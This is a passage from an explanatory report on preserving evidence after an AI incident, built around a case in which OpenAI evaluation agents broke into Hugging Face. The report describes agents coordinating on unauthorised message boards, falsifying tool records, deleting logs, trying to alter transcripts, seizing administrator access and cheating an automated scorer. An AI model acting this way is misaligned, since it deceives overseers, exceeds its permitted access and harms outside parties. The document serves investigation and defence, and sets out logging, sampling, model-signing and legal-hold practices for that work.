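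The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified record, so the share of individual records that are false is much lower. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one known case and many transcripts have gaps. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it acknowledges that highly successful tampering might leave no trace. It argues that agents capable of that would also have left some less successful attempts, and it found none between the obvious and the undetectable. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same transcripts that are in doubt.

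Investigators can still use these transcripts, but a tool result alone no longer proves what happened. According to METR, agents had to take preparatory steps that are visible in their transcripts, so investigators can see where the records become doubtful. Agents also tried to alter entries already in their transcripts, but apparently had not succeeded by 13 July.

The agents' reasoning text helped to expose the false records. Several agents wrote in it that a falsified result had worked, and METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. An operator that saved only the tool records would have lost this evidence. Agents may not always disclose falsification in their reasoning, so it also needs checking against other records.

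The best protection is to record an agent's actions where it cannot reach the recorder. Some agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI's software recorded those separately. Other useful recorders include the machine that hosts the sandbox, a network gateway outside the sandbox, and the serving program, which handles all text going into and out of the model. The services an agent contacts also keep logs.

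Investigators can then compare these records. If the transcript shows an agent downloading a 2 MB document at 09:15 and the gateway log shows it sending 400 MB to the same address, the transcript is false or incomplete. Checking every action may take too long, but investigators can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen tool records all match the network logs, investigators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records have a mismatch of that kind. When a sample has no mismatches, this 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records checked. The comparison doesn't cover actions that never used the network.

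### The copy of the message board

METR's investigation drew mainly on the transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which was a folder in Artifactory's cache. The full copy contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these had names that began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had to split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. METR identified over 70,000 messages, made up of about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and some that it could not classify. Nearly a quarter of the files were incomplete or corrupted. The large difference between the numbers of entries and messages is a good reason to state exactly what a total counts. An OpenAI researcher also helped METR examine the other 18.8 million entries. Most seemed to come from agents cheating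 on their tasks, but they did not look like deliberate messages.

OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and to the cluster it ran on, so they may have been able to change or delete messages. METR searched the transcripts for attempts to do this and found some, but none that succeeded. However, it had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July, when agents had the most control. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to make them. Daily copies in write-once storage would have shown whether agents had changed or deleted messages.

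Any agent could post to the board under any name, so a name did not prove who wrote a message. On 13 July, one agent reported accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then started signing important messages with cryptographic keys, but METR counted only 429 signed messages by the end of that day, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR had to trace messages back to their authors' transcripts before it became confident that each name usually belonged to one agent.

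### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's domain name, the vulnerabilities involved, and the rented sandbox that agents used as a base. For METR's third visit in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript showed contact with the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the first set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

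The first set of transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR had discovered the problem by taking 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searching the transcripts for their authors. It found only three of the 15. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six, which shows that a failed search doesn't prove a record is missing. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them, a figure that METR considers slightly too low.

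Choosing transcripts by intrusion keywords can bias the findings. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) joined the attack. If a keyword search returned 270 agents that took part and 15 that did not, an investigator who treated those 285 as typical would conclude that 95% of agents took part. The search would also miss most of the agents that read about the attack and refused to join, which might help explain why the others agreed.

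METR substantially revised its account once it had the larger set. It learned only during the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool records. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. METR had also improved its searches by then, so the larger set was probably not the only reason for these discoveries.

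Selecting by contact with the board also misses any agent that never used it. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere in Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. METR considers this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

### Missing times and lost history

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not restore the missing timestamps in the time available, so METR estimated them. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they checked the system clock or received a dated reply from a website. METR used these moments as fixed points and spread the other actions evenly between them.

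For example, suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. The method would place step 110 at 14:05. But if step 101 ran a program for nine minutes, step 110 happened at about 14:09:30.

METR tested its method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR's times were right to within seconds for the ten that were fixed points, and to within a few minutes for the ten that were estimates. The larger test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. Where they were far apart, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

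These times are good enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July, but not which of two agents acted first if they were only seconds apart. One estimate placed a falsified record before the message board existed. METR now thinks either the timing or the identification of the record was wrong.

Parts of some transcripts were missing. Resetting a container returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4% of what agents did after they found the board. Other transcripts seem to end too early. An operator can avoid this kind of loss by sending each entry to a separate server as soon as it occurs and by logging the resets.

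### Measuring how much is missing

To measure the gaps in the larger set, METR randomly sampled 100 messages, not counting files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. It then had AI agents search all the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each message, although such agents make mistakes. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent that posted the message but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a reset had removed that part. They could not trace the remaining message.

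METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, whereas a list of messages taken from the transcripts would have shown nothing missing.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, which a confidence interval can express. Suppose investigators trace 95 of 100 messages. The share is p = 0.95, the sample size is n = 100, and z = 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence. The simplest formula gives a margin of error of:

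z × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.043

This puts the true share between 90.7% and 99.3%. But the formula works badly for shares close to 100%. If investigators traced 99 messages, for example, the upper limit would be about 101%. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 matches in 100 messages, this comes to (0.9692 ± 0.0468) / 1.0384, or 88.8% to 97.8%. Investigators with this result should therefore allow for the possibility that about 11% of the messages have no match in their transcripts. A larger sample narrows the range. For 380 matches in 400 messages, it is 92.4% to 96.7%.

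For the 99 messages in METR's results with a known agent, the same formula gives an interval of 94.6% to 99.8%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports. For the 93 messages with a known action, the interval is 86.3% to 96.6%, which fits the estimate of a bit over 90%.

These intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample. They don't cover messages on other channels, messages deleted before 20 July, or agents that read the board without posting. Sampling messages also favours agents that post a lot. On each draw, an agent with 500 messages is 250 times as likely to come up as an agent with two.

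### What Hugging Face reconstructed

Hugging Face worked from different records. The company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Most of the actions failed, according to the company's account in Fortune. The company published the resulting timeline on 27 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes it as giving exact commands and times to the minute.

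The logs have weaknesses too. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, so 17,600 is a minimum. The logs also came from a machine the attacker had been using. METR quotes OpenAI as saying agents had full control of the rented sandbox from which they launched the attack. If the logs came from that sandbox, the agents could have altered them. A victim in this position should compare recovered logs with records from its own servers, preferably ones the attacker never reached.

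The two investigations agree on when the attack ended. The last action in Hugging Face's timeline came after its security team had cut network access on 13 July, and METR's transcripts show agents losing access that day. The start is less clear, as Hugging Face's timeline begins two days before the date METR gives for when the agents first managed to read files from the company's servers. The timeline may include the agents' early activity on the sandbox, which METR dates to the morning of 9 July.

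Hugging Face and METR also reached different conclusions about motive. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the agent wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records of other agents' runs as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail, and many agents had both motives.

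Hugging Face wrote about one "agent", while METR counted about 700. Logs of actions can show in detail what an attacker did, but they may not show why it did it or how many agents were involved. METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack, so its account doesn't independently confirm them.

### Keeping logs long enough

These comparisons are possible only if the records have been kept. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed stored evaluation runs and found breaches dating back to April. If it had deleted its records after 60 days, all the April runs would have been gone before July. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

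Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete transcripts quickly. The transcripts METR studied were often many millions of tokens long. At five million tokens each and about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts would take up about 26 GB. Disk images and full recordings of network traffic are much larger, so an operator may have to delete those sooner.

CoSAI recommends deciding during system design how long to keep data, because storage and other resources are limited. A practical arrangement is to keep transcripts, tool records and network summaries for a year or more and bulky recordings for a few weeks, and to suspend deletion automatically when a serious alert arrives. Transcripts that contain personal data may need shorter limits, because privacy law can require the operator to delete them.

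## Copying and sealing the weights and the settings that ran

Anyone with access and enough disk space can copy a checkpoint. It is harder to establish which checkpoint was running during the incident and what else shaped its replies, because a developer may keep dozens of checkpoints of one model and run them with different settings, all under the same name.

### Why a model's name is not enough

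GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is also a commercial product. OpenAI says the agents in the evaluation ran without the product's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and without the classifiers that screen customers' requests for dangerous cyber activity. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with a commercial product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. An investigator who bought access to GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the tasks might therefore see nothing unusual and wrongly clear the model.

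A family name is even less precise, because it can cover models with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July ran on a different internal model. It came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training.

### What the manifest records

Investigators can avoid this confusion with a manifest, a list of the exact files and settings that ran, with a hash for every file.

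| Component | What to record | Why the name doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Path, size and hash of each file | Checkpoints from different days can share a name |
| Adapters | Small add-on sets of weights, and which users' requests used them | One customer's adapter can cause a fault that nobody else sees |
| Numerical precision | Bytes per weight and the rounding method | Operators often round weights to save memory, which can change answers |
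| Tokenizer | The files that split text into tokens, and the template that joins messages | The same text can reach the model as different tokens |
| System prompt | Full text and the time of every change | Operators can rewrite it in minutes |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, length limits, reasoning effort and any random seed | Each request can have its own |
| Safety classifiers | Versions, thresholds and whether each was on | Test runs often leave them off |
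| Routing rules | Which requests went to which model or server | One public name can cover several models |
| Serving software and hardware | Program, driver and compiler versions; make of chip | A compiler bug can affect one make of chip only |
| Retrieval index | The documents, the index and the software that built it | Documents change daily |
| Tool versions | Code version, permissions and network access of each tool | An update can give an agent new powers |

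The reasoning effort setting, which limits how long a model may work on a problem, is easy to overlook. OpenAI gave the ExploitGym agents a range of limits, some far above those in its products, and found that agents with higher limits were more likely to use the message board. A test at an ordinary product setting could therefore underestimate how likely the agents were to use it.

Responders should read the settings from the running system where they can, because someone may have edited the configuration files since the service last started. If a setting changed during the incident, each period needs its own manifest. No manifest should contain passwords or access keys, since many people will eventually read it.

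### Copying, hashing and sealing

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Stop overwrites and scheduled deletion. Training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints and deletes an old one whenever it saves a new one, so the training job may have to pause as well.
2. Copy the files from the machines that served the model. Copy the official version too, from the registry where the developer keeps its releases.
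3. Hash each file in both copies and compare the results.
4. Write the hashes and settings into the manifest, then hash the manifest.
5. Sign the manifest and get a timestamp from an outside service.
6. Store the sealed copy and the working copy in separate accounts with different administrators.
7. Check the working copy against the manifest before each use, and record the result.

Deployed files often differ from the registry files for innocent reasons, though a mismatch may also mean that someone tampered with the model. Operators convert weights to a lower precision or divide them among several chips, and either change gives every file a new hash. An investigator can repeat the conversion on the registry copy and check whether the result matches the deployed files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it into memory.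 If the operator did this and kept the results, investigators have good evidence of what the server loaded.

The hash of the manifest, or root hash, identifies the whole collection. If someone changes one number in one of a model's 400 weight files, that file's hash changes, which changes the manifest and the root hash. An investigator can therefore identify the exact version of all 400 files and every setting by quoting the root hash in a report. The manifest needs a standard order and layout, because listing the same contents in a different order would produce a different hash.

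Hashing a very large model takes less time than people may fear. A model with one trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB. If one hashing stream processes 1.5 GB per second (an assumed speed, which depends on the processor), the times are:

One stream: 2,000 GB ÷ 1.5 GB/s ≈ 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes

32 streams: 2,000 GB ÷ 48 GB/s ≈ 42 seconds

The second figure holds only if the storage can supply 48 GB per second. At 10 GB per second, hashing takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds however many streams are running. An ordinary hash function reads a file from beginning to end, so parallel streams need separate files. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing sections of each file separately. The manifest then has to state the section size so that others can repeat the calculation. Copying is often slower than hashing. Even at full speed, copying 2 TB over a 10-gigabit network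 connection takes about 27 minutes.

### The OpenSSF signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signed manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a model with its hash and has one digital signature covering the whole list. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The checker first confirms that the signature comes from the expected signer, then hashes the files again and compares each hash with the list.

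OMS suits evidence well because the signature is separate from the model, so nobody has to alter or repackage the original files. One signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. In June 2025, a section for custom information, such as hardware or model version, was still planned. Investigators can instead save the settings as a text file and sign that file along with the weights.

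The signing key should never be on the affected system, where agents could steal it, as they did at OpenAI. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a log, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to sign a model in the company's name unnoticed. The log can be public or private. A private log keeps an unreleased model secret, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it.

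Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, while IBM labels its own model signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing tools.

A valid signature proves less than it may seem to. It shows that the holder of a key vouched for these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that:

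- the files were intact before signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and therefore recommends signing at both points.
- the signer told the truth. A developer can sign a false statement about the training data, and the signature will still be valid.
- the model is safe or free of backdoors.
- the signed files are the ones that ran.

A model's signature could serve a claimant as well as the developer, by helping to prove that the harmful model was exactly the one the developer released. CoSAI therefore goes too far in claiming that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

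As with logs, an outsider should hold the hash. If the company under investigation gives the root hash to a regulator or an outside lawyer on the first day, it can't later substitute a different checkpoint without being caught.

### When to keep training records

The final weights can show that a model tends to cheat, but seldom how it learned to. OpenAI's models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To investigate how cheating was learned, OpenAI researchers searched the saved reasoning and actions from millions of these attempts and found some in which agents had broken the rules and still earned a reward. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a positive score.

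OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI could measure these trends only because it had kept the transcripts. METR's investigation did not confirm them, and its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

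| Record | Question that fails without it | When to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | When did the tendency appear? | The weights may be the cause, or nobody has tested them yet |
| Optimizer state (running averages that guide each update) | Would training have turned out differently with one change? | Investigators may want to rerun part of the training |
| Training data | Did particular examples teach the behaviour, and did someone plant them? | Poisoning is possible, or the fault follows a topic or phrase |
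| Reward records and training transcripts | Did training reward the behaviour? | The model learned by reinforcement and cheated, deceived or exceeded its limits |

Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints from a training run, and the first behaves well but the last does not. If the change was abrupt and lasting, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Six tests are enough to place the change between two neighbouring checkpoints. With only the final checkpoint, the investigator can't date the change. For a gradual increase, like the one OpenAI found, the investigator needs to measure many checkpoints instead.

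Optimizer state takes the most storage of these records. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each weight. At 4 bytes each, they take up 8 TB for a trillion-weight model, four times the size of the weights. Without the optimizer state, a developer can restart training from an old checkpoint, but the run will not continue as the original did. It makes sense to keep optimizer state for a few checkpoints around the suspected change and release the rest.

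Investigators also need to know the conditions of training. OpenAI's internal model trained while agents could use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. To find out whether this taught the model to look for such routes, investigators must establish which runs had access and when.

It is safer to freeze everything at first and release records as the investigation rules out causes. If the cause is a faulty document in the retrieval store, for example, most training records are irrelevant. But establishing that may take weeks, and automatic deletion could remove those records in the meantime.

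### Systems that learn while in use

Some systems keep adjusting their weights after release, so the registry copy is not the model that acted. Suppose a bank's fraud detector learns from new transactions every ten minutes, starting on the hour. At 14:07 it wrongly blocks thousands of payments, and at 15:25 responders stop the updates. The investigator needs the version from 14:00, but the weights on the server have changed eight times since the incident, and the registry holds last month's release.

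Recovering the weights that ran is simple if the operator saved every version. If it saved one only at midnight, investigators have to reapply the next 84 updates, using the same data in the same order. Small differences in arithmetic can build up, so the result may be close to the original but not identical. If the saved versions or update data are missing, a copy of memory from the incident may be the only source of the weights.

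Saving every version is practical when the system updates only an adapter. An adapter with 50 million weights at 2 bytes each takes up 100 MB, so 144 updates a day take up 14.4 GB. The operator should also write the current version's hash into every log entry, so that investigators can match each decision to the weights that produced it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider chain of custody unsolved for components that keep changing. A practical minimum is to record who stopped the updates, when, and which update was last. An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory raises the same problem, so the manifest should include the memory as it was at the time of the incident.

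### Containing a dangerous model and examining it

It is dangerous to leave a model that has attacked another company where staff or other agents can run it, but the model is also the best means of testing explanations of the attack. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to contain the model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it. It moved the affected family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them, which normally means replacing the encryption keys. According to a 28 July update to its public notice, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. OpenAI told METR that the model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

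Keeping fewer copies gives a thief, an agent or a careless colleague fewer chances to start the model again. But removing files from their original locations can destroy evidence of which copy ran where and whether the copies were identical. OpenAI didn't mention hashes or an inventory when it described the move. A company in this position should record each file's location, date and hash before removing it. It should take the hash before encryption, because encryption changes the file, and have two people hold the keys separately, because the evidence can't be read if the key is lost.

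Sealed storage keeps the model from running. It protects best against theft and further attacks, and leaves the fewest opportunities to alter the evidence. But nobody can use the model to test an explanation, and outsiders have to trust the developer about what is in storage.

Under supervised access, examiners run a working copy of the model on isolated machines at the developer's site while staff monitor the session. The weights stay on the premises. Examiners can test explanations themselves, but every session carries some risk, and they depend on the developer for equipment and permission. METR's team worked on transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and a similar arrangement could let examiners work on a model.

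Sealing the model first and opening a working copy later is usually the best compromise. The working copy needs stronger isolation than the setup that failed, so its environment should not include a shared package server like Artifactory. An outsider should watch the hash check before the first session, and staff should delete the working copy after the last one. OpenAI's approach permits this, since it allows models back into use for particular tasks with restrictions on their network, prompts and environment. OpenAI should also set a date for deciding whether to open a working copy, because investigators can do little with a model that stays sealed indefinitely.

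### Linking an output to a version

Even a perfectly preserved model may not be the one that produced a disputed reply. The version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for would close this gap. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a security framework for software supply chains, draws a useful distinction. A software attestation is a signed statement about a file or set of files. Remote attestation is a different technique, in which hardware vouches for the software a machine is running. Full proof for an AI reply would need both, in roughly this order:

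1. The developer signs the model's manifest.
2. The server hashes the files as it loads them, and its hardware signs a statement containing the root hash and the identity of the serving software.
3. For each reply, the server signs a receipt with the time, the root hash, and hashes of the full input and the reply.
4. The customer keeps the receipt with the conversation.

In a dispute, an investigator could hash the saved conversation, compare the result with the receipt, and ask the provider for the model whose root hash is on the receipt. If the provider supplied a newer version instead, the root hashes would not match. The full input includes retrieved documents and the system prompt, which the customer may never see, so the provider would have to preserve them.

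The 2025 work on OMS and Sigstore provides the first step. Maruseac and colleagues report plans to add the model version, training data sources and hardware to the signed information. For the second step, some chips can already provide evidence of what software they are running when they are in confidential-computing mode. But NVIDIA's snapshot tool failed in this mode, so an operator may have to choose between proving what ran and copying its memory. Neither OMS nor Sigstore's model signing links an individual reply to a model version.

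Until receipts exist, an operator can record the root hash in its own logs, but outsiders then have to trust those logs. A customer can save the time, request number and reported version of every reply. It can also send the provider the same few test questions each day, with the randomness turned down. A sudden change in the answers suggests an update, though an update might not change them.

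## Legal duties before the system is repaired or data is deleted

An operator that has sealed copies of the logs and weights may still not be legally free to repair the system or resume deleting old records. Some laws require it to tell an authority first, others set a minimum time for keeping records, and privacy law may require it to delete the same records sooner.

The most direct rule on repairs is in the EU's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and safety components of regulated products. If such a system causes a serious incident, its provider must report the incident and investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of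 the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has to inform the authorities before changing the system but doesn't need their permission. However, the rule refers to investigations "following the reporting" of an incident, and the provider may have up to 15 days to report. Read literally, the rule would let a provider spend two weeks changing the system before it reports anything. That would defeat the rule's purpose, so a careful provider will follow it from the time it learns of the incident.

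### What counts as altering the system

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists three factors: whether the change affects components involved in the incident, whether it makes data unavailable to investigators, and whether it makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct. The last three rows below use the draft's examples, and the first three apply its reasoning to other common actions.

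| Action | Is it an alteration? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test a working copy | No | The original stays as it was |
| Block the network or divert traffic from outside | Usually not | No component changes, though remote logging may stop |
| Send test questions to the live system | Sometimes | The system may save them to memory or overwrite older records |
| Update software, replace hardware or change settings | Yes, if the component was involved | Investigators can no longer examine it as it was |
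| Overwrite training data or disable monitoring | Yes | Investigators lose data they need |
| Modify log files | Yes | The sequence of events becomes harder to establish |

The draft is broader than the Act. The Act restricts investigations that alter the system, whereas the draft would require notice of any change that could harm the assessment. An emergency patch would therefore need advance notice under the draft, even if it wasn't part of an investigation.

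Neither text expressly addresses emergency containment. The Act probably doesn't prohibit it, because Article 73(6) also requires corrective action, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* lists suspending the system among the duties of deployers, the organisations that use it. Responders can usually avoid this uncertainty by isolating the system without changing it. If only a change will stop the harm in time, they should make it, record what they did, and tell the authority immediately.

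### Whom the rule binds, and from when

Article 73(6) applies to the provider. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the provider's obligations, which would include the rule against altering the system.

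Some important systems fall largely outside the rule. Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the same is true for providers in fields where another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties. The restriction on altering a system follows from an Article 73 report, so it probably doesn't apply to a faulty infusion pump that has injured a patient. Medical-device law has its own reporting rules.

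The starting date of Article 73 is harder to determine. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But the delayed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

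There are two plausible readings of when Article 73 takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as already in force for many regulated products. On that reading, the Omnibus brought the duty forward, because the original Act would have delayed it for products until August 2027. The other reading is that Article 73 can have no practical effect until Article 6 applies. Older systems may be exempt for even longer. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the high-risk obligations generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, following Article 73(6) now requires little more of a provider than sending an email.

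### How long providers and deployers must keep logs

Three other articles cover logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial law.

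All three articles are in the delayed part of the Act. If Article 73 already applies, a provider may therefore have to avoid altering a system even though the Act does not yet require the provider to give that system a log.

Six months can also be too short. If a hiring system rejects an applicant unfairly on 10 January and she complains on 1 July, a company that keeps logs for the minimum period has about nine days to stop their deletion. These articles don't extend the period automatically when an incident is discovered, so someone has to issue a legal hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion.

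### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under Article 55 instead. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed in 2025, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

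The Code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the response and a root cause analysis. The company must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years. The Code has no equivalent of Article 73(6), so a company could change the model it is reporting on and still meet every deadline.

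Lawyers disagree about whether these duties covered the Hugging Face breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before release and ties the Article 55 duty to market access. The main model involved was an internal model that OpenAI had never released. However, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code's duties as covering a model's whole life cycle. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. Herbosch also notes that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The argument for exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved.

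The date a company becomes aware of an incident matters as much as the length of the deadline. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the two incidents, would have expired on 25 July. To check the starting date, a regulator would need the incident log and staff messages from June and early July, when OpenAI's responders were already dealing with the agents' activity.

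OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. Hennis suggests that companies may report doubtful cases partly because signatories to the Code recognise that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code, companies also use information about near misses when they reassess risks, even though the AI Act doesn't mention near misses. A company that deletes the records of every harmless escape would lose this information.

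### Reporting laws in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, the three laws define the term identically, so a developer only has to decide once whether an incident qualifies. There are four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
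2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

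LawAI considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach qualified. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents did bypass network controls and falsify records, and the evaluation tested their hacking skills rather than deception. But they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and a developer could argue that this doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

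California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 allows 72 hours to report an incident.

A duty to report is different from a duty to keep evidence. A developer could send California an accurate report on day 15 and delete the transcripts on day 16 without breaking the reporting rule. SB 53 does require developers to keep some material for five years, but that material is information they redact from documents published under the law. The duty to keep transcripts and weights more often comes from the prospect of a lawsuit.

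### Legal holds and lost electronic records

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even if no one has filed one yet. A death, a customer's angry letter or a public admission can be enough to trigger this duty. The company's lawyers then normally issue a written legal hold. It should list the people, systems, dates and types of record covered, and the deletion jobs that engineers need to switch off. It also needs to cover staff chats and phones, where messages may disappear automatically, and records that suppliers hold for the company.

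Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens if electronic records are lost. A judge considers three questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the records for a current or foreseeable lawsuit?
2. Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore them or replace them from another source?

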